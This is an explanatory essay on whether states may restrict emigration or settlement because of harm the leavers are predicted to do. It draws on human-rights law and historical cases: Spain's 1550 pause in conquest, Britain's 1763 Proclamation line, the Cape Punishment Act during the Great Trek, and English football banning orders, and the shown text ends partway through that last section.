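# Restricting emigration or expansion because of harm the leavers are predicted to do

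## The question and the right to leave

International law treats emigration as a human right, though not an absolute one. Governments have stopped people from leaving to make them serve in the army, pay their debts or stand trial, and sometimes because officials expected them to do harm after they left. Governments have also kept settlers out of new territory because of the harm they were expected to do, and some writers now want to restrict the settlement of Mars, expansion to other stars and the spread of advanced AI systems for the same reason.

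The common question is whether an authority may stop a person or group from leaving because it predicts that they, or their descendants, will later attack or dominate others. Domination here means a standing power to interfere with others at will, whether or not anyone uses it. A settlement that could cut off its neighbours' water at any time would dominate them even if it never did so. A *preventive restriction* limits someone's freedom because of predicted harm, rather than to punish harm already done. The *leavers* are the people, groups or agents who want to depart or expand. The *third parties* are those who would suffer the predicted harm and belong to neither the departing group nor the authority restricting it.

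### Other reasons for keeping people in

States impose most exit bans for reasons other than preventing future violence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4* (2025), a digest of case law, describes bans on people who had avoided military service, owed tax or child maintenance, faced criminal charges or were in child custody disputes.

Punishment is, in principle, the easiest of these to separate from prevention. A prison sentence also keeps a person in the country, but a court imposes it for something the person did. The two are harder to separate when the would-be traveller has a criminal record. Bulgaria barred some convicted people from going abroad until they had been through formal rehabilitation, and the Court held in 2011 that the conviction alone could not justify this. The government would have needed to justify the ban by what the person was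 likely to do next, which would have made it preventive.

Debt cases do involve a prediction that the debtor will leave the country to escape payment, but the harm predicted is the loss of a sum already owed. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a travel ban on a debtor only while it helps to recover the money, and not as a punishment for being unable to pay. The main UN treaty on civil rights likewise forbids states to imprison anyone merely for being unable to fulfil a contract. A debtor can also end the matter by paying, while someone whom officials expect to become violent has nothing comparable to hand over.

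Writers on emigration have argued most about the loss of skilled workers, or "brain drain". A nurse who leaves a poor country does nothing to anyone abroad, but her patients at home suffer because she is not there. This differs from a predicted attack by the person leaving, though the two are easily confused because both involve future harm. In *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, the philosopher Kieran Oberman (2016) sets out what a state would have to show before it kept her in. Any limit on a right of this kind must be necessary, effective and proportionate. A brain-drain ban also forces one group of people to stay and help another, so the nurse must have a duty to assist her compatriots and a duty to do it from inside the country. Without those duties, the state comes close to using her as a tool. Oberman thinks the duty to assist can arise from training at public expense, or simply from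 other people's need. He thinks the duty to stay lapses if she faces persecution or dire poverty, is separated from her family, or can help enough by sending money home.

An authority that fears an attack wants the leavers only to refrain from attacking anyone, which is already everyone's duty. It does not need their labour. Oberman's two extra conditions are therefore met almost automatically, and in that respect a preventive restriction is easier to defend than a brain-drain ban. It is harder to defend in another respect, because an attack requires a further decision by the leavers or their children, which they may never make. The nurse's absence, by contrast, follows from her departure itself, even if its effect on patients is uncertain.

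Brain drain and predicted violence also differ in their remedies. The legal scholar Erick Sam argued in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation* (2023) that a country of origin should sometimes be free to tax its emigrants on their worldwide income, and to restrict emigration only where the tax fails. Money can replace some of what a departing doctor would have contributed, but it is poor compensation for an invasion. European law also lets a state restrict departure for security or to prevent crime, but not to protect the country's economic well-being. This rules out the most obvious argument for brain-drain bans, while a state could still try to justify a restriction by predicted violence.

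### The right and its exceptions

The right to leave is the legal and moral claim to depart from any country, including one's own. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it. Article 13(2) of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone this right, along with the right to return to their own country. The Soviet Union, which did not allow free travel abroad, opposed the article and then abstained from the vote on it, according to Utrecht University's *Article 13*. Article 29(2) allows the law to limit rights in order to protect the rights of others and to meet the just requirements of morality, public order and "the general welfare".

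The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) turned the right into treaty law. Under Article 12(2), "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." Article 12(3) allows a state to restrict that freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law, is consistent with the treaty's other guarantees, and is necessary to protect national security, public order, health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The list of purposes does not include general welfare, which the Declaration had included.

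Of these grounds, national security would cover only some of the harm that emigrants might do abroad. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a set of rules for reading the Covenant's exceptions, confine it to protecting the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. A government that expects its exiles to return with an army can use this ground. A government that fears they will harm people on another continent would probably have to rely on the rights and freedoms of others, a ground whose wording has no territorial limit. When rights conflict, the principles give special weight to those that the Covenant protects without exception, such as freedom from slavery. A well-founded prediction that emigrants would enslave people would therefore count for a great deal. The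 remaining ground, public order, is flexible, since the Council defined it as the sum of rules that keep a society functioning.

Article 4 of the Covenant also allows a state to suspend some rights, including the right to leave, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. On the Council's reading, the danger must be actual or imminent, so a state may not impose emergency measures because of a distant forecast or a mere "apprehension of potential danger".

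The right to leave does not oblige any other country to let the leaver in. The European Court of Human Rights describes it as a right to leave for any country that will admit the person. Third parties with a functioning border can therefore protect themselves by refusing entry, which matters when a government claims that only an exit ban will protect them. The court's version of the right does not bind the United Kingdom, Greece, Switzerland or Turkey, which have not ratified the protocol that contains it.

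### Necessity and proportionality

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained these tests in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). According to the Committee, the right to leave covers permanent emigration as well as holidays. A state may not make departure depend on the traveller's purpose or on how long they mean to stay away, and refusing a passport counts as a restriction because people cannot usually travel without one. People therefore do not have to give a good reason for leaving. The Siracusa Principles explicitly place the burden of justifying a restriction on the state.

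The Committee wrote that a restriction must do more than serve a permitted purpose. It must also be capable of protecting the interest in question, be the "least intrusive instrument" that could do so, and be proportionate to what it protects. If officials expect a man to attack someone abroad, they must ask whether keeping him at home would prevent the attack, since he might hire somebody or choose a victim nearby. They must then ask whether a milder measure, such as warning the police at his destination, would work as well. If none would, they must weigh the gravity of the attack against what he loses by staying, which differs between a weekend trip and a life abroad with his family.

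Oberman also argues that a state cannot justify restricting emigration as necessary to prevent a harm that its own misrule produces. He grants that East Germany may well have needed the Berlin Wall to keep its society functioning, but only because the regime had failed in so many ways, and it could have corrected those failures.

The Committee also set conditions for the law itself. Its criteria must be precise, it must not give officials unlimited discretion, and exceptions must never become the norm. People whom a state stops are entitled to reasons and quick proceedings. The Committee said that holding state secrets is not by itself a sufficient ground for keeping someone in, but that limits on settling in areas where indigenous or minority communities live could be allowed. The second example concerns movement inside a country, but it is the closest the document comes to the old problem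 of settlers harming the people already living there.

The ban on discrimination probably limits predictions about whole groups the most. A state may not restrict departure based on race, religion, political opinion, national origin or birth. People often use these same traits to predict how a group will behave, and a prediction about someone's descendants is by definition based on birth. In a mild modern example, North Macedonia's border officials turned back Roma citizens, citing a rise in unfounded asylum claims that was straining relations with the European Union. The European Court's guide lists the episode as a restriction on the right to leave.

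How likely must the harm be? The Committee put no figure on it. The European Court of Human Rights comes nearer to an answer by requiring concrete signs that the risk exists and continues to exist. Its judgments show roughly where the floor is:

- Being the brother-in-law of a dead Mafia boss is not enough, without other evidence, to support police supervision.
- Religious belief or practice cannot be the sole basis of a restriction.
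- An acquittal does not rule a restriction out, because evidence too weak to convict may still support a reasonable fear of future crime.
- A measure that applies automatically, with no look at the individual and no later review, generally fails.

Pressure from abroad does not lower this minimum standard. The Court rejected a Bulgarian travel ban on a man whom the United States had deported, although Bulgaria feared that other countries would tighten their visa rules for its citizens. Even a United Nations sanctions listing may not be enough to justify a restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications* (2009) records that Belgium breached Article 12 in the case of two people on a UN sanctions list.

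Together, these rules allow preventive restrictions on named individuals based on evidence about them, but leave very little room for restricting a population because of what some of its members, or their grandchildren, might do.

### Whose interests meet, and what an authority can do

A restriction on leaving affects several groups. The people it stops lose the life they meant to lead elsewhere. Without it, third parties stand to suffer the harm if the prediction is right, and they usually have no vote in the country that decides. Those who stay behind also have a stake, because people who are stopped from leaving may turn on them, or because they may simply want the leavers gone.

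The restricting authority is the fourth, and it is rarely neutral. It may want to keep taxpayers, soldiers or critics within reach, and it can hide that motive behind a more respectable prediction of harm. In a 1955 booklet for its agitators, East Germany's ruling party described people who left for the West as going to serve imperialists and militarists. By 1961 more than 3.5 million people had left, and the state had reason to stop them whether or not they would serve militarists.

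An authority that takes a prediction seriously can choose among five main responses:

- A ban refuses departure outright, usually by withholding a passport or turning the person back at the border.
- A delay holds the leavers until a date or an event. Compulsory service before emigration, which the philosopher Gillian Brock defends for skilled workers, takes this form. Brevity helps to justify a delay but does not excuse it from the legal tests; the European Court found against France over a passport that mattered for only a month.
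- Conditional departure lets people go on terms that travel with them, such as a court's continuing jurisdiction or a monitor. Sam's tax on emigrants is a brain-drain version.
- Payment to stay offers the leavers something in return for not going. They keep the choice, though the offer also rewards anyone who can make a plausible threat to leave.
- Punishment afterwards lets everyone go and acts only against those who do harm. It restricts nobody in advance, but it comes too late for the first victims and works only if somebody can still reach the offender.

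Although punishment afterwards is not a preventive restriction, it belongs on the list because it is how the law treats most people most of the time. Under the least-intrusive rule, an authority that wants a ban has to explain why later punishment would not be enough.

### Three terms for judging predictions

A public library can illustrate three terms. Suppose that 3 per cent of borrowers never return their book. That figure is the *base rate*, the share of a whole group that goes on to do the predicted harm. Now suppose the librarian refuses to lend to people who seem unreliable to her. Anyone she refuses who would have returned the book is a *false positive*, a person under restriction who would have done no harm if left free. She cannot find out who these people are, because they never get the chance to return a book. If someone she refuses keeps a book from the next town's library instead,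 her refusal has caused *displacement*, moving the harm to another place or victim rather than preventing it. Similarly, a government that stops a violent man from travelling may displace his violence onto his neighbours.

### The seven cases

Seven cases follow, of which four are restrictions that governments have imposed and three are largely proposals. Spain in 1550 and Britain in 1763 and 1836 tried to hold back expansion on colonial frontiers. More recently, states have barred football supporters from travelling, stopped would-be foreign fighters at the border, and tried to keep scientists who know how to build weapons from taking that knowledge elsewhere. The proposals concern settlements on Mars, expansion to other stars and advanced AI systems. The cases differ in who makes the prediction (a crown, a police force, a lone writer), how far ahead it reaches (from the next match to many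 generations), and whether it concerns a named man with a record or beings who do not exist yet. An argument that justifies keeping one violent supporter at home next week may not hold when all of these change, and comparing the cases can show which change makes it fail.

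## Colonial frontiers: Spain in 1550, Britain in 1763 and 1836

Empires usually sent settlers out, but Spain and Britain sometimes tried to hold their own subjects back. Spain suspended new conquests in the Americas in 1550 while scholars debated whether conquest was just. In 1763, Britain forbade its colonists to settle west of a line along the Appalachian Mountains. In southern Africa in 1836, Britain let settlers leave but kept them subject to its criminal law, an early example of allowing departure on a condition. The leavers were colonists, many of them armed, and the people they were expected to harm were indigenous. In each case, the empire imposing the restriction had already taken indigenous land itself.

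### Spain's pause in conquest

By 1550 Spaniards had been conquering parts of the Americas for more than half a century, so people had a long record from which to predict what the next expedition would do. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapa, had done the most to publicise that record. He had once held Indian labourers himself in the Caribbean. His *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies*, written in 1542, describes much the same events in each region from Hispaniola to Peru: an armed company arrives, kills or seizes the local rulers, and shares out the survivors as workers. Whatever their character, captains usually raised the money for an expedition themselves and had to recover it in gold and forced labour.

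According to the 1552 account of his debate at Valladolid, translated in part in *Bartolomé de Las Casas debates the subjugation of the Indians, 1550*, Las Casas concluded from the record that the conquests were tyrannies and that it was impossible for them not to be. This implied that every future expedition would be a tyranny too.

The crown had already tried to regulate the colonists instead of stopping them. McCrea's *Tentative Testimonies* credits Las Casas's writings with inspiring the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of Indians and tried to limit landowners' claims to their labour. *The Laws and ordinances newly made by His Majesty*, in Fordham University's text, orders royal courts to free slaves at once unless the holder can show legal title. Colonists resisted so fiercely that the laws became unworkable in some places. In Peru they rebelled, and in 1546 killed the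 viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. By then Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, had repealed the article that would have phased out private grants of Indian labour.

In 1549 the Council of the Indies, which governed Spain's American possessions, advised Charles V to stop licensing expeditions until theologians and jurists had worked out how to conduct them justly. Charles halted new conquests in April 1550, and a panel of more than a dozen theologians and officials met at Valladolid that summer, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. The order applied only to new conquests, so it returned no land and freed nobody the Spaniards had already subjugated.

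Las Casas's opponent was Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had never been to the Americas. According to *Human rights, Christianity and conquest* (Lyons, 2023), Sepúlveda opened on 15 August with a three-hour speech. Both men accepted that spreading Christianity was the goal, but they disagreed about whether war was a just means. Sepúlveda argued that the Indians' idolatry deserved punishment, that they were by nature fit to be ruled, and that conquest would make preaching easier. He also argued that war would save the innocent people whom Indian priests would otherwise sacrifice.

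This last argument was itself preventive, and Las Casas answered it by disputing Sepúlveda's figure of 20,000 sacrifices a year in New Spain, roughly modern Mexico. He put the number below fifty and said that Spaniards had sacrificed more people to greed every year than the Indians had to their gods in a century. His figure was almost certainly too low, since archaeologists have found the remains of a rack of hundreds of skulls under Mexico City, but his comparison does not depend on it. A case for war to prevent a predicted harm also has to include an estimate of the harm the war will do.

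The judges met again in 1551 but never reached a collective verdict. Both men claimed to have won, and officials were still asking one judge for his written opinion in 1557. The crown began to allow expeditions again in 1556.

The pause was only partial even while it lasted. Pedro de Valdivia was invading southern Chile in 1550, and that October he reported to the emperor that he had cut off the hands and noses of two hundred prisoners. He had done this before the order was issued, but he went on founding towns in Mapuche country until Mapuche fighters killed him in 1553. Orders from Spain took months to arrive, and the commanders they were meant to restrain were often the people best placed to enforce them.

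Philip II, Charles's son, issued permanent rules in 1573. His ordinances replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification". They required settlers to seek friendship first and explain the benefits of Spanish rule, but still allowed force against people who resisted. Juan de Oñate led settlers to New Mexico under these rules in 1598 and, as the expedition's commander, was also the one who enforced them there. After people at Acoma Pueblo killed eleven of his soldiers, his men destroyed the town and killed several hundred people. Oñate then sentenced the surviving men over twenty-five to lose a foot and spend twenty years in servitude.

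Las Casas correctly predicted that conquest would remain violent. But he blamed Spanish cruelty for nearly all the deaths, whereas most historians now think epidemics killed more people than soldiers did. Some add that forced labour, hunger and flight made the epidemics much deadlier. Even a peaceful Spanish settlement would have brought smallpox, so a ban on war alone would have prevented only part of the disaster.

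The crown also wanted the pause for its own reasons, as it hoped to stop conquerors from becoming a hereditary nobility across the ocean. It could accept a pause for reflection, like the one some writers now propose before expansion to other stars, but it could not easily give up conquest, because it took up to a fifth of the precious metals the conquerors found. The king was free to reject any answer from Valladolid.

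### Britain's line of 1763

Britain acquired a vast interior from France at the end of the Seven Years' War, and in May 1763 many of the peoples living there went to war against the British. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had cut back the gifts and gunpowder the French had supplied, and settlers were moving into the Ohio valley. An alliance with the Odawa leader Pontiac as a prominent figure captured most of the British forts around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio country. During the siege of Fort Pitt, the British garrison gave Lenape envoys blankets from its smallpox hospital.

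The Board of Trade, which advised ministers on the colonies, had been planning a western boundary before it knew how serious the war was. News of the war's seriousness hurried ministers along, and George III issued the Royal Proclamation on 7 October. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *The Royal Proclamation of 1763* reproduces the text from the original London printing. The proclamation reserved for Indigenous nations the land west of the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. Colonial governors could no longer authorise surveys or grant titles there, and settlers already there had to leave. Indigenous people could now sell land only to the Crown, at a public meeting.

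People with a licence could still cross the line to trade, so the measure restricted settlement more than movement. It was also provisional. In the copy held by the Maryland State Archives, the king reserves the land "for the present" and restrains the governors until he makes his further wishes known.

The Proclamation had several motives, and one of its clauses combines two of them. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Proclamation of 1763* quotes the king's reason for leaving Indigenous nations undisturbed in their hunting grounds, which was that this was "just and reasonable, and essential to our Interest". That interest was partly financial, because the war with France had nearly doubled the national debt and any settler who provoked a raid might oblige the army to mount a campaign. When the Board of Trade looked back on the Proclamation in 1772, it said the two main objects had been to keep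 settlements close enough to the coast to trade with Britain and to keep the colonists under British authority. It did not name the safety of Indigenous people as a main object.

The prediction behind the line, that settlers would cause violence on the frontier, came true within weeks. In December 1763 a band of Pennsylvania frontiersmen, the Paxton Boys, killed twenty Conestoga people who lived peacefully under the colony's protection, well east of the line, where settlement was still allowed. In January 1768 a settler named Frederick Stump and his servant killed ten Indigenous people in central Pennsylvania. The authorities arrested Stump, but an armed crowd freed him from jail. The line did not protect Indigenous people who lived east of it, and the courts could not punish settlers whose neighbours would not allow a trial.

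Enforcement against squatters failed as well. Soldiers burned cabins in the Monongahela valley in the 1760s, but the settlers came back. In 1768 Pennsylvania threatened to execute those who refused to leave, with little effect. The army gave up Fort Pitt in 1772 to save money.

The historian Woody Holton, in *Forced Founders* (1999), takes the Proclamation's effect more seriously. Virginia's land speculators, including George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, needed secure titles before they could sell western land, and officials could refuse to issue them. A family that built a cabin needed no title. The Proclamation was therefore a serious obstacle to rich speculators but a weak one to poor settlers. That seems right, and it makes "unenforced" too simple a description of the measure, although the poor settlers were the ones living beside the people it was meant to protect.

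In 1767 Washington privately told his land agent that the Proclamation was "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians", and asked him to find good land beyond the line. The Crown soon began to move the boundary by treaty. In 1768 the Cherokee agreed to a new line at Hard Labour, and the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, sold a huge area south of the Ohio River at Fort Stanwix. Sir William Johnson, the Crown's superintendent for Indian affairs in the north, accepted a larger sale than London had authorised. The Shawnee, who hunted on much of that land, had not agreed to sell it. Another treaty with the Cherokee, at Lochaber in 1770, moved the line west again. By 1774 Virginia was at war with the Shawnee over land sold at Fort Stanwix.

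The colonists resented the line even as it was failing. American Battlefield Trust's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* describes it as the first of several British measures to tighten control, and as one cause of the breakdown in relations between Britain and the colonies. In the Declaration of Independence, the colonists complained that the king had made it harder to obtain new land. Independence ended British authority over most of the frontier, and the new republic had much less reason to stop its own voters from settling there.

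The Proclamation's rule about who could buy land, and how, survived in Canada. Officials could apply it in a land office without patrolling a mountain range. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada traces the constitutional recognition of First Nations' rights to the Proclamation and to the promises that accompanied it at Fort Niagara in 1764. The rule did not stop the Crown from buying land on terms that were poor for First Nations.

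### The Cape: a law to follow the emigrants

The Cape Colony, at the southern end of Africa, already had laws against crossing its frontier when thousands of its farmers left. Britain had taken the colony from the Dutch, and most of its settlers were Dutch-speaking farmers known as Boers. According to South African History Online, about 15,000 people left between 1834 and 1840 in a migration later called the Great Trek.

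The emigrants' reasons for leaving bore directly on what they would do next. In 1828 the colony had given its indigenous Khoikhoi and other free people of colour equality before the law, and Parliament then abolished slavery from 1834. In the manifesto he left behind, the Boer leader Piet Retief complained of vagrants, poor compensation to owners for freed slaves, and insecurity on the frontier. He promised that the emigrants would take nobody's property and would preserve "proper relations between master and servant".

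Historians disagree about how much each grievance mattered. Lancaster (1980), in *A Reappraisal of the Governorship of Sir Benjamin D'Urban*, points out that most emigrants came from the eastern districts, which had fewer than 8,000 of the colony's 34,000 slaves, and concludes that losing slaves was probably secondary. Macmillan (1929), in *Bantu, Boer, and Briton*, agrees that few frontier farmers owned slaves. But almost all of them had black or mixed-race servants, and he thinks horror at those servants' legal equality drove the farmers out. The desire for more land also mattered, as did the recent war with the Xhosa on the eastern frontier and Britain's decision to hand back the territory it had seized.

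If Macmillan is even partly right, the people who left were disproportionately those who most wanted to escape laws protecting their workers. He adds that their departure made it easier for the Cape to adopt its 1853 constitution, which gave people of all colours the vote on equal terms. Protecting people inside the colony therefore shifted some of the harm to people outside it.

Officials considered stopping the emigrants and decided they could not. In 1834 D'Urban asked his attorney-general for advice. The reply, which Lancaster reproduces, listed seven proclamations and ordinances that restricted crossing the frontier. The oldest, from 1778, carried the penalties of banishment and loss of cattle. The attorney-general could not suggest how to enforce these laws. He wrote that people with little property would always be able to slip away in such a thinly populated country.

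Macmillan reports the same legal advice differently, as an opinion that the governor had no legal power to stop the migration. Lancaster concludes that the Trek was illegal but that the government was too weak to prevent it. Lancaster's reading fits the quoted document better, because the quoted passage is about practical difficulty and the advice lists seven laws.

Ransford's *Pillar of Smoke by Day* quotes Andries Stockenström, lieutenant-governor of the eastern districts, as saying that he knew of no law that prevented British subjects from leaving to settle in another country, and that such a law would be "tyrannical and oppressive". Later writers have sometimes credited him instead with the view that no law could stop people from emigrating. Apparently he was either mistaken about the law or thought the old frontier rules did not apply to permanent emigration. His objection to exit bans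 was moral, and close to the modern right to leave. When Retief complained to him in September 1836, Stockenström answered that he could not prevent the farmers from going, and that if they would be happier elsewhere he would advise them to go.

In May 1837 he told D'Urban that the Boers would probably reduce the Africans they met to landless dependence on white farmers, as the Khoikhoi had lately been. He said he had this from Dutchmen and not from "over-sensitive philanthropists". Lord Glenelg, the British minister for the colonies, took a similar view later that year, writing that the emigrants' motives were those that had always "compelled the strong to encroach on the weak".

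Parliament responded with the Cape of Good Hope Punishment Act. The University of Illinois Library's *An act for the prevention and punishment of offences* dates it to 13 August 1836, before most of the emigrants had left. The Act applied the Cape's criminal law to British subjects in neighbouring territory as far north as 25 degrees south. That parallel is about 600 kilometres north of the Orange River, which the emigrants crossed on their way out. South African History Online places it just below the town of Warmbaths in the northern Transvaal. The Act did not forbid anyone to leave, but any emigrant who committed murder or robbery south of the parallel would, in theory, face trial in a Cape court.

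The Act provided no police to enforce it. Captain Allen Gardiner, a former naval officer living at Port Natal (now Durban), became one of the first magistrates under it. In March 1837 he asked for weapons, constables and a secure jail. D'Urban's council refused, with regret, because London did not want the expense or responsibility of governing Natal. The council also predicted that the Act would not work in distant places, where it would be extremely difficult to bring offenders to trial or find witnesses. D'Urban complained that Gardiner had a legal right to act as a policeman but had neither the money nor the men to do it.

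The Act's 25-degree limit also gave emigrants who wanted to avoid British courts a reason to keep going. Hendrik Potgieter, one of their leaders, urged the others to settle beyond the Vaal River because, he said, the Act did not apply there. This was true only north of the limit, and in 1845 he founded the town of Ohrigstad just beyond it.

### What the emigrants did

Macmillan called Stockenström's forecast "only too accurate", though the fighting began with attacks by both sides. The Ndebele, a powerful kingdom on the inland plateau, killed a party of emigrants near the Vaal in 1836. In early 1837 the Boers surprised the Ndebele settlement at Mosega and inflicted heavy losses without losing any men. By the end of that year they had driven the Ndebele ruler, Mzilikazi, north towards the Limpopo River. In February 1838 the Zulu king Dingane had Retief and some sixty companions killed after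 they came to conclude a land treaty. His army then attacked the emigrants' camps. The emigrants lost 362 men, women and children in Natal that year, and more than 200 of their servants died. In December they defeated the Zulu army at Blood River, killing perhaps 3,000 men.

Retief's party had helped to create the danger. Dingane had demanded that they first recover cattle from another chief, Sekonyela, and they did so by seizing Sekonyela in a missionary's house and keeping him bound for three days. The missionary John Philip heard in Basutoland that one of Dingane's councillors watched this and asked whether they would treat Dingane the same way. They answered that they would if he proved to be a rogue, and the councillor told Dingane.

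After they had won, the Boers set out to control where Africans lived in Natal, which self-defence does not explain. They had described Natal as empty, but many Africans had taken refuge in its wooded valleys during the Zulu wars and came out after Dingane fell. The farmers wanted to keep some of them as workers and move the rest away. In August 1840 their assembly limited each farm to five African families, who received a plot in return for labour. The next year it resolved to move the "surplus" south, onto land that the Mpondo chief Faku claimed with some justification.

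The Boers also took children. In December 1840 a Boer force attacked the Bhaca people over stolen cattle and returned with about 3,000 animals and seventeen children, whom farmers kept as "apprentices". This practice, later known as *inboekstelsel* or "booking in", became common in the Transvaal. An official registered a captured or supposedly orphaned child to a master, and the child worked for him without pay, usually until 21 for women and 25 for men. Boer law prohibited slavery, and apprentices were in theory free at the end of the term. But masters could transfer them for payment during it, and those who had grown up far from their families often had nowhere to go when it ended.

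Britain eventually intervened with soldiers rather than magistrates. The new Cape governor, George Napier, sent troops to Port Natal in December 1838, and Britain had annexed Natal by 1845. Many Boers then moved back over the mountains, beyond British control. In 1852 Britain, which had once claimed the right to try these emigrants for their crimes, recognised the independence of those beyond the Vaal. The agreement banned slavery there and let the Boers buy British ammunition, but prohibited sales to Africans.

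Ransford calls the Punishment Act an "empty gesture". Lancaster agrees that it could not have contained the Trek but argues that it mattered later, because it added to the powers that Cape governors used as high commissioners over neighbouring territories. In 1900 the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that a later statute had replaced the Act and kept its provisions, while allowing trials in Natal as well as the Cape (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 February 1900 vol 79 c798*). The law worked better once Britain had courts and officials nearby, but by then the emigrants had already taken much of the land.

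### Foresight, enforcement and motive

The people who predicted harm on these three frontiers were largely right, but their task was easy because they were mostly predicting that existing harm would continue. Spaniards had been enslaving Indians, and settlers had been taking land in Pennsylvania and the Cape, for decades before anyone restricted them. Bad predictions therefore explain little of what went wrong. The restrictions failed because they were hard to enforce and because imperial governments gave other goals priority over protecting the people beyond the frontier.

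An older generation of historians would reject even the first part of this. Lancaster describes a "settler" school, including George McCall Theal, that set out to defend the Cape colonists against their critics. Theal's *History of South Africa* (1908) was long a standard work. Defenders of the Trek argued that its aims were peaceful, that the land was empty and that the emigrants had been attacked.

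This defence is partly right. The Barolong at Thaba Nchu, themselves victims of the Ndebele, gave the emigrants food and oxen. Macmillan, a critic of the Trek, thought Dingane's overthrow was an "undoubted boon" to weaker peoples in Natal. A fair account of the harm has to subtract the violence that the emigrants ended. But the claim that the land was empty is unconvincing. Macmillan argues that the surviving communities on the plateau lived in sheltered places with permanent water, exactly where a Boer farmer would want to settle. The removals and the use of child apprentices also cannot be counted as defence against Dingane, who was dead by the end of 1840.

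Lack of means is harder to separate from lack of will. Lancaster cites more recent historians, among them John Galbraith, who see D'Urban as a capable governor with too few resources to bring order to the frontier. That is probably true of D'Urban, but London decided what resources he had. In 1844 James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, compared frontier settlers who wanted protection to farmers on the slopes of Vesuvius who expected compensation for an eruption. A junior minister reminded him that the government had sent many of those settlers there.

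Other critics saw the British government as the greater danger. *The Wrongs of the Caffre Nation*, a British polemic, called Britain "a scourge to the Aborigines" for breaking treaties and seizing land. (Its title uses a colonial word for the Xhosa that is now a serious slur.) The history of the Xhosa supports much of this charge. The emigrants went around Xhosa country on their way north, and it was mainly British armies that broke Xhosa power. In December 1847 Britain annexed the territory it had given back eleven years earlier.

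## Football supporters barred from travelling

England and Wales use passport and port controls to keep certain football supporters at home when matches take place abroad. The British government of 1763 had no comparable way to stop a family from crossing the Appalachians. Since 2000, courts have been able to impose banning orders on people who have no conviction for a football offence but whom police expect to join in violence. English courts class these orders as preventive rather than punitive.

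The policy assumes that some men travel to fight and that there would be no riot without them. *Football Banning Orders, Proportionality, and Public Order Policing* (Stott and Pearson, 2006) traces how Parliament came to rely on this theory. After England supporters rioted at the 1988 European Championship, a new law let courts stop people convicted of football-related offences from travelling to matches. Courts rarely used it. When a riot by England supporters ended a match in Dublin in 1995, it emerged that only two people had ever been under such an order. Foreign police usually deported troublemakers without charging them, so English courts had no conviction to act on. The sponsors of a 1999 bill tried to allow bans on suspects too, but dropped the idea because they feared the controversy would use up their parliamentary time.

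During the 2000 European Championship in Belgium and the Netherlands (Euro 2000), television showed Belgian police turning water cannon on England supporters in the main square of Charleroi. Police arrested 965 England supporters over the course of the tournament, and Parliament passed the Football (Disorder) Act within weeks.

### How a ban works

The 2000 Act rewrote part of the *Football Spectators Act 1989*, which still governs the system. A *banning order* bars someone from football grounds in the United Kingdom and requires them to report to the police in connection with certain matches abroad. A court that convicts someone of a listed offence must normally add an order to the sentence.

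The police or the Director of Public Prosecutions can also ask magistrates for an order "on complaint", which requires no conviction. They must prove that the person has at some time caused or contributed to violence or disorder, in Britain or elsewhere. This conduct need not involve football, and "disorder" includes threatening or insulting words. The magistrates must also have reasonable grounds to believe that an order would help to prevent violence or disorder at football matches. If both conditions are met, they must make the order. Magistrates may consider video recordings, ejection from a ground or deportation by another country, but generally nothing more than ten years old. The person can appeal to the Crown Court, and so can the police if they lose.

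An order lasts three to five years, or six to ten if it accompanies an immediate prison sentence. After two-thirds of that time, the person may ask the court to end it.

The travel restriction applies only during a "control period", which normally runs from five days before a match abroad until the match ends. For a World Cup, ministers have started it about ten days before the first game. A banned supporter must hand in their passport and can collect it when the tournament is over. They need permission to travel elsewhere in the meantime, according to the government's *Disruptive fans banned from World Cup in Qatar* (2022). Breaking the rules can lead to six months in prison, a fine or both.

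Police at ports can also stop people who are not under a banning order. According to the Home Office's 2018 press release *Hooligans blocked from going to World Cup*, the person must have caused or contributed to violence and disorder before, and the police must judge that the person still poses a risk. A court then hears the case within 24 hours.

### Gough v Chief Constable of Derbyshire

Two Derby County supporters, Carl Gough and Gary Smith, challenged the complaint procedure soon after it came into force. Gough had one conviction for violence, from 1998, and Smith had one from 1990. Neither offence was related to football. The police had compiled a "profile" of each man, listing occasions when officers had seen him at matches or near trouble. Magistrates in Derby banned both men for two years.

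The United Kingdom has not ratified the European protocol on the right to leave, so the men relied mainly on a 1973 European Community directive that required member states to let their nationals travel to other member states. They argued that a government could not cite public policy to stop its own citizens from leaving. Even if it could, they said, these bans were disproportionate, since drug dealers and paedophiles were free to leave the country. They also argued under the European Convention on Human Rights that the orders interfered with private and family life and were in effect criminal penalties, which magistrates were imposing without the protections of a criminal trial.

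The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in March 2002. According to *Human rights for football hooligans?* (Deards, 2002), the judges held that the directive allowed restrictions on grounds of public policy, and that preventing violence abroad was important enough to justify them. They relied on British interests: other governments had asked for help, hooliganism damaged the country's reputation, and English clubs might lose their place in international competitions. They did not rely on the need to protect people abroad, because the European Court of Justice had earlier ruled that the Netherlands could not justify limits on cold calling by the need to protect consumers in other member states.

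Deards regrets this, because a supporter's home state is best placed to identify and prove the risk he poses. Her objection applies well beyond football, because a court that cannot directly take into account the safety of people abroad has to find a domestic interest that happens to coincide with it.

The court accepted that the bans were proportionate if magistrates considered each person individually and made an order only on strong grounds for thinking he was prone to football violence. It helped that exemptions were easy to get. A banned person had to show that he was travelling for a reason other than the match, but officials had granted all eighty or so applications received, including one from Gough.

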